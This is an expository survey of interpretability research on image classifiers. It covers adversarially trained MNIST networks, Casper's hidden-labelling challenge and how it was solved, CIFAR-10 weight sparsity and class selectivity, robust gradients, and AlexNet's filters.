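The attack cannot change the difference for a pixel that is blank or fully inked, but it can push a grey pixel to either extreme. The filters work well on MNIST because most pixels are close to 0 or 1, but they would discard much of a photograph, which is full of intermediate values. Mądry and colleagues did not establish whether the second layer of their network subtracts its inputs in this way.

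The second layer also becomes easier to read. Only three of its 32 input channels carry any signal, and all three are versions of the original image. The second layer therefore works much like an ordinary first layer, and a person can draw its remaining weights as small pictures of what they respond to in the digit. The output-layer weights looked similar in all three networks, but the biases varied much more between digits in the two robust networks, with nearly the same pattern in both. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are especially easy to attack and that the network has learned to predict them less readily.

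Mądry and colleagues describe all these features as intuitive, but the features alone don't make a network robust. When they built the features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple attack fooled it on every test image. A small network may not be enough either, even though the larger one has idle filters. When they trained much smaller networks against the same attack, training could end with a network that gave the same answer for every image.

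### How the thresholds affect attacks

The description of the first layer helped people predict how the network would fail. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) cites the nearly empty first layer as a reason to try attacks that don't use gradients, including some that change pixels by more than 0.3. The paper reports at least one kind of altered image on which the robust network did worse than an undefended or well-regularized one.

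Thresholds could help explain this. Below the threshold, the ReLU's output and gradient are both zero, so an attack that follows the gradient can't detect that a larger change to that pixel would have an effect. The network can therefore appear more robust than it is. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) attributes this hypothesis to earlier researchers. It found similar thresholding filters in another robust MNIST network, but the number of such filters was not consistently related to the network's performance or to the misleading gradients.

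Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* that Mądry and colleagues' network had not learned better features of digits. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before classification protected nearly as well against pixel changes of up to 0.3. The network also classified some unrecognizable images as digits with high confidence.

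The two teams disagree about attacks that limit the total size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) instead of the change to each pixel. Mądry and colleagues reported considerable resistance to such attacks, while Schott and colleagues found that the network was as easy to fool as an undefended one. Schott and colleagues' result is more convincing because they also used attacks that rely only on the network's outputs, which can work even when the gradients are flat. Their findings fit the first-layer weights, which suggest that the network resists small changes in brightness without better representing what a digit looks like.

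### The hidden-labelling challenge

In February 2023, Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, relabelled the MNIST images using a secret rule. About half of them received the label 1 and the rest the label 0, regardless of which digit they showed. He trained a small convolutional network on these labels, published it and offered a prize for stating the rule and explaining how the network worked. Contestants had the images but not the labels. Casper told them that there were two labels, that the network was 95.58% accurate on the test set, and that the rule could be stated in one sentence. He also gave them an image of a handwritten 1 as a clue.

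Heimersheim and Hobbhahn solved the challenge, starting from the network's last hidden layer, whose 200 units feed into two logits. They subtracted one logit's weights from the other's and treated the result as a direction in the layer's activation space.

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most. Two directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the 200 activations. Plotted along these two directions, the images formed a V, with those labelled 0 at the corner and those labelled 1 along the two arms. The network therefore distinguished two kinds of image that shared the label 1.

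Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used feature visualization to work out what the arms were. Optimizing images for the principal components and the arms gave no clear result at first, so they visualized all 200 units one by one. Many of the images looked something like a 1 with some stripes, and many others looked like the negative of that. Units of the first kind pushed images along the right arm, and units of the second kind pushed them along the left.

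This suggested that the network was measuring how much an image looked like a 1. They ran the clue image through the network, and it landed at the tip of the right arm. The image at the tip of the left arm was a 0, which didn't help. They then inverted the clue, replacing each pixel value c_i with 1 − c_i, and the result lay exactly in the direction of the left arm.

Finding the exact rule took some trial and error. They compared candidates by how cleanly each separated the network's two answers and how closely it tracked the first principal component. The best one was a dot product. If x holds the pixel values of an image on a scale from 0 to 255, and c holds those of the clue from 0 to 1, the label is 0 when

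−17,305 < x·(c − ½) < −7,762,

and 1 otherwise. About 29,000 of the 60,000 images fall inside this band, 17,000 above it and 14,000 below it. The rule matched 96.2% of the network's labels.

Of the 200 units, 48 detect the 1, 31 detect its inverse, and 121 do nothing useful. All the useful units raise only the score for label 1, so the network outputs 0 by default when neither group is active enough. Adding up the templates would have largely hidden the rule because the 1s and the inverted 1s cancel, as with the two ReLU units that compute |x₁ − x₂|.

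### Disabling and resampling the units

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first tested their explanation by setting the activations of each group to zero, but the result was confusing. The group of 31 units lowers the score for label 1 when an image does not resemble the inverted 1. Setting those units to zero removed this negative contribution, so the network labeled nearly every image 1.

They therefore replaced each unit's activation with the lowest value it took on any image in the data set. Disabling the 31 units this way reduced agreement with the original labels to chance, about 50%, on images closer to the inverted 1, but barely changed it on images closer to the 1. Disabling the 48 units did the reverse. These results are strong evidence that the two groups have separate functions, and the failed first attempt shows that zero is not always a neutral value when disabling units.

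For a stricter test, they used causal scrubbing. If an explanation is correct, it should be possible to replace a unit's activation with its activation on any other image that the explanation treats as equivalent, without changing the network's answer. They did this for all 200 units at once:

| Unit | Source of the replacement activation |
|---|---|
| One of the 121 idle units | Any image |
| A detector that should be inactive | Any image on which it should also be inactive |
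| A detector that should be active | An image with nearly the same value of x·(c − ½) |

After these replacements, the network gave 93% to 94% of the images the same label as before. The share fell below 93% only when the values of x·(c − ½) could differ by more than 1%. Always answering 0 would have preserved only about half of the labels, so the explanation captures most of what the network does. Neither the rule nor the grouping of the units explains the labels that changed.

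### Two versions of the same rule

Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, later revealed the rule he had used. An image gets the label 1 if its L1 distance to the clue image is small or large, and 0 if the distance is medium. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding pixels. It looks quite different from a dot product, but for black-and-white images the two rules are equivalent. If x_i and c_i are both either 0 or 1, then

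|x_i − c_i| = c_i − 2x_i(c_i − ½),

which a reader can verify by trying all four combinations. Adding this up over all the pixels gives

Σ_i |x_i − c_i| = Σ_i c_i − 2x·(c − ½).

The first term on the right is the amount of ink in the clue, which is the same for every image. Whenever the dot product rises by 1, the distance therefore falls by 2, and a band of medium distances corresponds to a band of medium dot products. A 3 × 3 example, with the middle column as the clue, shows this:

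| Image | Ink on the clue's stroke | Ink elsewhere | x·(c − ½) | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clue itself | 3 | 0 | 1½ | 0 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Ring of eight outer pixels | 2 | 6 | −2 | 7 |
| The clue inverted | 0 | 6 | −3 | 9 |

Grey pixels make little difference. The formula for a pixel is exact if either x_i or c_i is 0 or 1. If both are grey, it overstates the distance by 2 min(x_i, c_i)(1 − max(x_i, c_i)), which is at most ½.

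The table also suggests a simpler way to understand the rule. The dot product is half of the ink on the clue's stroke minus half of the ink elsewhere. Dividing the two cut-offs by 255 gives about −68 and −30, so an image gets the label 0 if it has roughly 61 to 136 more pixels' worth of ink off the stroke than on it. No handwritten digit looks like a blank 1 on a solid black square. The images that the network classifies as inverted 1s are digits with a lot of ink away from the clue's stroke, which explains why the most extreme one was a 0.

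The solvers' rule is nearly the same as the true rule, so most of its 3.8% disagreement with the network probably comes from the network's mistakes. The network is 95.58% accurate on the test set, so the true rule would disagree with it on about 4.4% of test images. But the solvers' rule describes only what the network should have learned, and a complete explanation of the network would also predict its mistakes.

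### The rule in one eigenvector

Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task. With two labels, there is one difference between logits to explain, so they had only one matrix to decompose into eigenvectors. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and the rest were close to zero. The large eigenvalue's eigenvector had weights of one sign where the 1 in the clue has ink and of the opposite sign elsewhere. The network squares an image's dot product with this eigenvector, so images close to that 1 and images close to its inverse both get a higher score for label 1.

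This network worked much better with biases, which Pearce and colleagues had left out of their digit classifiers. The cut-offs suggest why. If s is the dot product x·(c − ½), with full ink now counting as 1, an image gets the label 1 if s is above about −30 or below about −68. This is the same as

(s + 49)² > 19².

Without biases, a bilinear layer can only add up products of two pixel values. Doubling the brightness of an image would multiply the difference between the logits by four without changing its sign, so the network could not compare an amount of ink with a fixed number. A bias acts like an extra pixel whose value is always 1, which makes both the shift by 49 and the comparison with 19² possible. Pearce and colleagues report that networks without biases learned other quadratic regularities in the training images, which did not generalize well.

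Two smaller eigenvectors seemed to fit details of the training images, and one of them penalized diagonal shapes. Stronger regularization removed both. Pearce and colleagues describe the rule as high cosine similarity to the 1 or to its inverse, but Casper used the L1 distance, which, unlike cosine similarity, depends on the overall brightness of an image.

Decomposing the weights produces the picture of the 1 directly, without a clue or any training images, and is faster than going through principal components and 200 visualizations. However, the method does not work on Casper's original network, and Pearce and colleagues already knew the answer when they interpreted the picture. The task also suits the method unusually well, since a single bilinear unit with biases can compute (s + 49)² exactly.

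### How the clue and the simple rule helped

Casper confirmed that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had found the correct rule. In most interpretability research, such a check is impossible because nobody knows the right answer. The challenge was harder than it looks from the solution, and several others who attempted one or both of Casper's challenges told him they were stuck.

The clue made the rule easier to find, though. Casper later regretted including it because one person had found the rule just by experimenting with the network's inputs and outputs. He is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the clue. This is plausible, since their visualizations also showed 1s and inverted 1s. But they would have had to work out which 1 the rule used, and seeing the clue first may have made the 1s in the visualizations easier to recognize.

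The labels also simplified the network, because the rule behind them depends on a single number, x·(c − ½). The 79 working units only had to detect high or low values of that number, and two principal components could describe most of their activity. A network that recognizes ten digits has nine independent differences between logits instead of one and must distinguish many more shapes, so the same plot would probably be much less informative.

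The explanation also leaves out the convolutional layers. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn showed what makes the 200 units active and how those units determine the answer, but not how the filters turn pixels into those activations. So their success isn't evidence for Olah's suggestion that nice-looking filters make a network easier to understand.

For his second challenge, Casper trained a small transformer, a type of network best known from language models, to predict the labels that a contrived formula assigned to pairs of numbers. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out how the network reached its answers, but argued that recovering the formula from it was not feasible. The network seemed to have learned to label each pair by interpolating between nearby training examples rather than by applying the formula.

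## Fully connected and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10

MNIST digits are centred and nearly black and white, which makes almost any network trained on them easier to read. CIFAR-10 photographs lack both advantages. Researchers have trained fully connected and convolutional networks on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, so any difference in readability between the two kinds must come from their connections or their training.

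A convolutional layer is a fully connected layer with two restrictions. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, illustrate this with an image of 2 × 3 pixels and a 2 × 2 filter, which fits in two positions. As lists of weights for the six pixels, the two outputs are

(f₁, f₂, 0, f₃, f₄, 0) and (0, f₁, f₂, 0, f₃, f₄).

The zeros make the layer local, and the repeated values mean both outputs share one filter. A fully connected layer of this size has 12 free weights. Locality reduces that to eight, and sharing reduces it further to four.

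*Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (Neyshabur, 2020) measures how much each restriction contributes to accuracy on CIFAR-10. It compares three networks that differ only in the first layer, which has about 38,000 outputs and feeds into two dense layers. The filters cover 9 × 9 pixels in three colours.

| First layer | Weights per output | Free weights in the layer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
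| Convolutional | 243 | about 36,000 | 87.05% |
| Local, without sharing | 243 | about 9.3 million | 85.86% |
| Fully connected | 3,072 | about 118 million | 78.63% |

Removing weight sharing lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing locality as well lowers it by another seven. Sharing matters much more to someone who wants to look at the weights, because the convolutional layer has about 150 filters to draw, while each of the other two layers has about 38,000 separate templates.

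After ordinary training, the templates of the fully connected layer are dense, with weights all over the image, although neighbouring pixels tend to have similar weights. A person can see that the network has learned some of the geometry of photographs, but not what any unit responds to.

### Removing weights during training

Neyshabur then tried to make the fully connected network discover locality by itself. The method, called β-LASSO, penalizes the absolute size of every weight and deletes the smallest ones. Each training step first updates a weight w by

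w ← w − η(∂L/∂w + λ sign(w)),

where L is the loss, η the learning rate and λ the strength of the penalty. It then sets w to zero if |w| is below βλ.

The penalty pulls every weight towards zero by the same amount, ηλ. Weight decay pulls in proportion to the weight's size, so its pull fades before the weight reaches zero. But the penalty alone would leave small weights crossing back and forth over zero, so the method also needs the cut-off. With β = 50 and λ = 10⁻⁵, one of the settings Neyshabur tried, the cut-off is 0.0005. A deleted weight returns only if a single update exceeds this cut-off. At the initial learning rate of 0.1, that takes a gradient of at least 0.005, so a pixel that helps a unit only slightly stays disconnected.

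Accuracy rose from 78.63% to 82.45% with the penalty alone and to 85.19% with the cut-off added, close to the 85.86% of the network with built-in locality. The first layer had fewer non-zero weights than the local layer but more than the convolutional layer.

The templates also changed completely. In the ones Neyshabur shows, the remaining weights lie in a small region of the image, spread thinly with gaps between them. Neyshabur's explanation is that adjacent pixels carry nearly the same information, so a unit can skip some and cover a larger area with the same number of weights. The paper describes the templates as local and sparse, and does not claim that they look like edges. They are more readable than the dense ones because a person can see which part of the image a unit uses, but a few scattered weights do not make it obvious what pattern the unit detects.

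How local a template looks also depends on how its weights are arranged in the picture. β-LASSO uses no information about which pixels are neighbours, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would not change its accuracy. The shuffled network's templates would look like random specks until someone reversed the shuffle. A fully connected network can therefore have a simple structure that is invisible in the obvious picture of its weights. We know the right arrangement in advance for photographs, but not for most deeper layers of a network.

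The sparse network still has a different template for each unit. Neyshabur did not try to make the units share weights, arguing that pulling weights towards common values would not help without some structure in the sharing. *Weight-Sharing Regularization* (2023) did try this, on a three-layer fully connected network. The network learned local patterns that recur at different positions in the image, much like copies of a convolutional filter, and was more accurate than one trained with β-LASSO in the same experiment. If the copies are similar enough, a reader could group them and look at one from each group.

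Convolutional structure seems to help most in the first layer, the only layer whose weights a person can draw directly on the image. *Interpolated-MLPs* (2024) mixed the weights of fully connected networks with those of a convolutional network. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 54.8% to 73.7% when all the mixed weights were in the first layer, but only from 56.4% to 60.3% when the same number were spread over six layers.

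### More images and shifted images

Bachmann and colleagues tested whether a fully connected network could do without such help if it had enough data. Trained on CIFAR-10 alone, their standard network reached 54.2% accuracy. Augmentation (randomly flipping, cropping and blending the training images) raised this to 72.3% after 5,000 passes through the data. A variant with shortcuts between layers reached 75.4%, still far below the 93.2% of ResNet18, a common convolutional network.

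They then trained larger versions of this variant on a preprocessed version of ImageNet-21k, with about 12 million images in some 11,000 classes, and adapted them to CIFAR-10. The best one reached 94.2% accuracy, or 95.5% when they averaged its logits over 100 crops of each test image. A network with no image-specific structure can therefore match a good convolutional one if it first trains on far more images than CIFAR-10 contains.

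Bachmann and colleagues plotted the first 25 templates of networks trained on larger and larger parts of ImageNet-21k. The templates became more structured and more local as the number of images grew, but only with augmentation. Without it, the templates of the same architecture remained largely structureless even after training on all 12 million images, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 69.9% instead of 91.5%.

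This is probably because cropping shifts the picture by a few pixels, so the same wheel or ear appears at many neighbouring positions. A template with large weights on a few unrelated pixels is then no longer useful. Gaussian noise had a similar effect on Pearce and colleagues' bilinear digit networks, where it removed stray weights near the border. Both methods change the training images without changing the class, which penalizes weights that depend on accidental details.

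These templates are weaker evidence about CIFAR-10 than the accuracy figures, since they come from the networks before the adaptation. Bachmann and colleagues also show only the largest of each pixel's three weights, for red, green and blue. A unit that compares red with green might have weights of (1, −1, 0) at a pixel, and one that responds to brightness might have (1, 1, 1), but both would appear as 1. The drawings can therefore show where a unit has large positive weights, but not whether it detects an edge, a colour or a difference between two colours.

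### Filters and deeper channels

The first-layer filters of convolutional networks are easier to name. Neyshabur notes that these networks learn filters similar to Gabor filters, which are patches of parallel stripes that fade towards the border and respond to lines and edges of one orientation. Replacing the first layer with actual Gabor filters makes a network less accurate, so the likeness is not exact.

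On CIFAR-10 these filters are often only 3 × 3 pixels, with 27 weights, nine for each colour. A filter with the same edge-detecting weights for all three colours responds to edges in brightness. A filter whose nine red weights are all 1 and whose nine green weights are all −1 responds to reddish patches and ignores edges in brightness. Filters this small can hold simple patterns like these, but hardly anything a person would recognize as part of an animal.

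A layer with 64 such filters also contains less variety than 64 pictures suggest. Praggastis and colleagues write the filters as the rows of a matrix W and apply the singular value decomposition,

W = U S Vᵀ,

which expresses every filter as a mixture of perpendicular patterns, ordered by how strongly the layer amplifies them. A filter with 27 weights needs at most 27 patterns, so 64 filters must overlap. In their own example, a digit classifier with 32 filters of nine weights each, there are only nine. They propose interpreting these patterns instead of the channels.

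But the decomposition leaves out the ReLU, which acts on each channel separately. If one filter is an edge detector f and another is −f, the decomposition finds a single pattern, although after the ReLU one channel responds to edges that go from dark to light and the other to edges that go from light to dark. The pattern alone doesn't show that the network can distinguish the two kinds of edge. Praggastis and colleagues cite earlier evidence that individual channels are easier to interpret than random directions. Their examples do not include a network trained on CIFAR-10.

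In deeper layers, the small size of the images becomes a problem as well. The convolutional network that Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, trained on CIFAR-10 has 11 layers of 3 × 3 filters, three of which move the filter two pixels at a time. Its dimensions determine how much of the image can influence a channel at one position:

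| Layer | Channels | Weights per channel | Part of the image that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 27 | 3 × 3 |
| 3 | 128 | 576 | 7 × 7 |
| 5 | 128 | 1,152 | 15 × 15 |
| 6 | 256 | 1,152 | 19 × 19 |
| 8 | 256 | 2,304 | 35 × 35, more than the whole image |
| 11 | 512 | 4,608 | 75 × 75, more than the whole image |

To name a channel, researchers often crop the image patches that activate it most strongly. In the third layer, each patch would have only 49 pixels and look like a few coloured squares when enlarged. By the eighth layer, the area that affects a channel is larger than a CIFAR-10 image, so cropping no longer narrows down what the channel responds to. An area of 35 × 35 pixels covers about 2% of an ImageNet crop and could show a frog's eye alone.

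Feature visualization has the same limit, because it can use only 32 × 32 pixels to show what activates a channel. A blurry result might mean that the channel has no simple meaning, or that its meaning can't be shown in so few pixels.

### Class selectivity and importance

One way to avoid judging pictures by eye is to measure how strongly a unit prefers one class. Morcos and colleagues computed a unit's average activity for each class, with the activity of a channel averaged over all its positions. If μ_max is the highest of these averages and μ_rest is the mean over all other classes, the unit's class selectivity is

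(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

It is 0 for a unit that is equally active for every class and 1 for a unit that is active for only one. A channel that averages 2 on frogs and 0.5 on the other classes scores (2 − 0.5)/(2 + 0.5) = 0.6.

Morcos and colleagues then disabled units one at a time, by setting their activity to zero, and recorded how much the loss on test images increased. They did this in a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. If the networks relied mostly on selective units, disabling those units should increase the loss the most.

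More selective units were not more important. On MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, and many highly selective units hardly mattered. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so less selective channels tended to be more important. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. The results were similar when the researchers replaced selectivity with mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several classes. They concluded that explanations based on selective units, or on images optimized for single units, may be misleading.

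Batch normalization, a common training method, can also make units less selective. It rescales each unit's activity during training, using the average and spread of that activity over a small batch of images. On CIFAR-10, it substantially lowered class selectivity and made the networks more robust to losing several channels. Networks that generalize well seem to depend less on any one unit. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture, the five that generalized best withstood the loss of channels better than the five that generalized worst.

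However, a unit can have low class selectivity and still be easy to name. For example, a channel could have an activation of 1 for all six animal classes in CIFAR-10 and 0 for the four vehicle classes. Its average over the nine classes other than the highest would be 5/9, so its selectivity would be only 0.29, although "animal" would describe it perfectly. A channel that detects vertical edges might score close to zero, because images in all ten classes contain vertical edges. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features of this kind.

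The negative correlation in the early layers is therefore weak evidence against readable units. An edge detector that contributes to every class should matter more than an early channel that happens to respond most to frogs. Averaging over the whole test set also makes selective units look less important, since a unit that only helps to recognize frogs can make a difference on about a tenth of the images. Morcos and colleagues did establish the narrower claim that a network does not necessarily depend on a unit that fires mainly for one class.

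### Replies and a training experiment

Later researchers questioned whether disabling single units is a fair test. If two channels both detect ships and either one is enough, disabling one does almost no damage, and both look unimportant. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) make this criticism in *Selectivity considered harmful* and summarize several replies to the earlier work. Amjad and colleagues confirmed the original result for single units, but selectivity appeared beneficial when they disabled more and more units together. Zhou and colleagues found that disabling a selective unit reduced accuracy for particular classes, though not always for the unit's preferred class. Gains in other classes often left overall accuracy unchanged.

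*Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2018) applied a different measure of importance to a shallow convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. It concluded that less selective units matter more for generalization, which is closer to the original result. Ukita measured selectivity for edge orientation and, according to Leavitt and Morcos, found that units with a strong preference for one orientation were more important than others. This fits the objection that class selectivity is the wrong measure for early layers, where edges are the most natural features to name.

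Leavitt and Morcos also avoided disabling units altogether. Even a perfect ablation can only show what happens to a network that has already come to rely on a unit, not whether it needed such a unit in the first place. They therefore changed the training loss to

cross-entropy − α × (average class selectivity).

A positive α rewards selective units, and a negative α penalizes them. In ResNet20, a small convolutional network, a negative α could reduce average selectivity on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy. Reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested.

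Leavitt and Morcos also searched for the most selective combinations of units and found that the penalty had reduced selectivity there too. This suggests that the penalty did not just move selectivity from single units to combinations, where a reader could still recover it.

This is stronger evidence than the ablations, because it shows that a network can classify CIFAR-10 well with hardly any units that stand for a class. The penalty would suppress even the hypothetical animal detector (selectivity 0.29). It would not suppress a channel for edges or textures that are equally common in all ten classes, so the low-selectivity networks could still contain units that a person can name. The experiment does not show how ordinary networks work, since ordinary training produces units that are more selective than the task requires.

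### Adversarial training and readable gradients

One can also examine which pixels affect the network's answer, instead of naming units. For a given image, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels gives the direction in which a small change would increase the loss fastest. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) drew these gradients for networks trained normally and for networks trained on adversarially altered images. For CIFAR-10 they used ResNets, and in one version the alterations could change each pixel by at most 4/255 of the full range.

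The gradients of the normally trained networks looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features of the object. The researchers only clipped and rescaled the gradients for display. They did not smooth them or add the kind of constraint that feature visualization uses to favour natural-looking images.

They also followed the gradients well beyond the size of the alterations used in training, to find the image with the highest loss within a wide range. For a normally trained network, the result looked like a noisy copy of the original. For an adversarially trained one, it often looked like an example of another class.

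Tsipras and colleagues explain the difference with a model that has one reliable feature and many weak ones. The label y is 1 or −1, and the reliable feature equals y 95% of the time. Suppose each of 10,000 weak features equals 0.03y plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but averaging them all reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the sign of the average matches y 99.9% of the time.

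| Classifier | Accuracy on normal data | Accuracy if an attacker can change each feature by 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| First feature only | 95% | 95% |

The attacker shifts every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, which reverses the sign of their average. The first feature is 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 does not affect its sign. Normal training favours the classifier that averages the weak features, whose gradient is spread over 10,000 features, while adversarial training favours the one that uses only the first feature, whose gradient has a single non-zero entry.

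They found the same behaviour in a linear classifier that separates the digits 5 and 7. After normal training, it had weights even on pixels only weakly correlated with the label, and adversarial training removed those weights. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, both in this model and in networks trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set.

It is less certain how closely these gradients match human perception. Tsipras and colleagues call their experiments "only exploratory". *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that claims of a match rest mostly on visualizations, and that confirming them would take a precise definition of alignment with human vision. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) replaced visual judgment with a standard measure of perceptual similarity, which it used to compare the gradients with the direction in which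 an image becomes more typical of the data. On CIFAR-10, the similarity increased with robustness up to an intermediate level and then declined, so more adversarial training does not always produce more readable gradients.

### What a gradient leaves out

Even a perfectly clear gradient doesn't explain what the hidden units do. In a linear classifier, the gradient is proportional to the difference between two templates, so a cleaner gradient means cleaner weights. In a network with hidden layers and ReLUs, the gradient combines the effective templates for one image. Each effective template sums the contributions of all the active units, and different sets of units can produce the same sum.

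Two small networks with positive pixel values x₁ and x₂ show this. The first adds its two units, and the second subtracts unit B from unit A:

| | Unit A | Unit B | Output | Gradient of the output | Output with B disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | ReLU(x₁) | ReLU(x₂) | x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) | x₁ |
| Second network | ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁) | x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) | 2x₁ + x₂ |

Both networks give the same output for every such image, so their gradients are identical too. But in the first network each unit depends on one pixel, while in the second, one unit counts the first pixel twice and the other corrects the error. Disabling unit B reveals this difference, which no gradient image could show.

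Adversarial training can also simplify a network's mechanism. Mądry and colleagues looked at the weights of their adversarially trained digit network and found that the first layer only thresholds the brightness of each pixel. For CIFAR-10, the evidence from Tsipras and colleagues consists of gradients and altered images, so it is unclear whether the units of those networks also became easier to read.

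## AlexNet

AlexNet is the first network in Olah's ranking that he says has quite a few units a person can understand. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it for the 2012 ImageNet contest. Five combined copies of the network left the correct class out of their top five guesses for 16.4% of the test images, compared with about 26% for the runner-up.

The network has five convolutional layers with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 channels, followed by three fully connected layers with 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 units. Excluding biases, the first layer has only 34,848 weights and the fully connected layers have about 58.6 million, but accuracy depends on the fully connected layers less than their size suggests. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a version that kept only the last of the three. Its top guess was wrong on 44.8%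 of the validation images, compared with 40.5% for their copy of the full network. Most of what AlexNet needs to recognize photographs can therefore fit into the convolutional layers, where researchers have looked for readable units.

### Ninety-six filters

Each first-layer filter covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights. The network applies it at every fourth pixel, which gives a grid of 55 × 55 outputs. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why a person can read these filters directly. They are large enough to show a pattern, and their three input channels are red, green and blue, so a drawing can show the weights as colours.

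Many of the filters are striped, similar to the Gabor-like filters that networks learn from CIFAR-10. The striped filters differ in orientation and in frequency (how closely the stripes are spaced). Other filters are soft blobs of colour. Each filter is 11 pixels wide, which is enough to hold several stripes. A 3 × 3 filter, like those in many CIFAR-10 networks, has room for one edge but is too small to separate broad stripes from slightly broader ones.

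The filters appear early in training. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) compared snapshots of an AlexNet and found that its first-layer filters closely resembled their final form after about three passes through the data (15,000 of 305,000 training steps). The later layers took longer to settle.

A network can classify photographs accurately without striped filters in its first layer, though. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) describes a network made only of convolutions in which the usual striped filters appear in the third layer instead.

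### The colour split

To train AlexNet efficiently, its designers split it between two graphics processors, with 48 first-layer filters on each. Second-layer channels receive input only from first-layer filters on the same processor, and the two halves first exchange information in the third layer. After training, one processor held mostly colourless striped filters and the other mostly coloured, low-frequency ones, although the designers had not specified this separation.

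*Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) suggests that a feedback loop causes this. First-layer filters are useful only if the second layer on the same processor can combine them, and that layer can build only on the filters it receives. Suppose there are four filters, for vertical edges, horizontal edges, red and green, and the second layer would benefit from detecting corners and red-green boundaries.

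| Processor 1 | Processor 2 | Corner detector (needs both edge filters) | Red–green boundary detector (needs both colour filters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical, horizontal | Red, green | Possible on processor 1 | Possible on processor 2 |
| Vertical, red | Horizontal, green | Impossible in the second layer | Impossible in the second layer |

Voss and colleagues' intuition is that if one processor happens to start with slightly more edge filters, its second layer will tend to combine edges, which makes further edge filters more useful there. They did not test this feedback loop, but they found that the split recurred when they retrained AlexNet, when they divided the first layers of other architectures in two, and when they trained those models on Places, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet.

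They also looked for the same grouping in InceptionV1, whose first two convolutional layers are not divided into branches. They applied a singular value decomposition to the absolute values of the weights between these layers, to find first-layer units that connect strongly to the same second-layer units. The strongest pattern separated coloured filters from colourless ones, and the next seemed to follow frequency. This suggested that the filters in a network with more than two branches would also separate by frequency. In a small ImageNet model with four branches, one branch was colourless and high-frequency, one mostly colourless and mid-frequency, one coloured and mid-frequency, and one coloured and low-frequency.

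The prediction makes the explanation more credible, although it comes from a single small model and Voss and colleagues classified the branches by eye. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (Brokman and Gilboa, 2022) describes the earlier observations of specialized branches as qualitative. Voss and colleagues saw only dozens of small clusters in AlexNet's later layers and could not be confident that these were more than noise.

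The split makes the picture of AlexNet's filters more orderly, but it isn't why the filters are readable. Networks without branches also learn striped and coloured filters, in no particular order.

### Tracing activity back to pixels

To see what the later layers respond to, Zeiler and Fergus traced activity backwards through the network. They ran a photograph through it, chose one strong activation in one channel, and set all other activations in that layer to zero. They then worked back towards the pixels, repeating the same operations at each layer:

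1. Undo the pooling. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block, so the method records where that value was. If a block contained 1, 5, 2 and 0, the signal returns to the position of the 5, and the other positions get zero.
2. Set negative signals to zero, as a ReLU does.
3. Apply the layer's own filters, flipped horizontally and vertically, which spreads the signal over the inputs that the filter had combined.

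The resulting picture shows the parts of the photograph that contributed to the activation. Zeiler and Fergus call the method a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. It needs no training and, unlike feature visualization, it starts from a real image.

"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" shows the nine strongest activations of randomly chosen channels, traced back to pixels, next to the image patches that caused them. Second-layer channels responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Third-layer channels responded to textures, such as mesh, and to text. Some fourth-layer channels responded to dogs' faces or birds' legs, and fifth-layer channels responded to whole objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs. The nine patches for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common, but the traced pictures showed that it was responding to grass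 in the background.

The channels were chosen at random, so these pictures are better evidence than a gallery of the clearest examples. However, they come from a modified AlexNet with smaller first-layer filters and later layers that are not split between processors.

The method also makes units look easier to read than they are. Zeiler and Fergus point out that the recorded pooling positions are specific to one photograph, so the traced picture resembles a piece of it. Some of the picture's sharpness therefore comes from the photograph. *Striving for Simplicity* applied the method to its all-convolutional network, which has no pooling positions to record, and got no sharp, recognizable structure for the higher layers.

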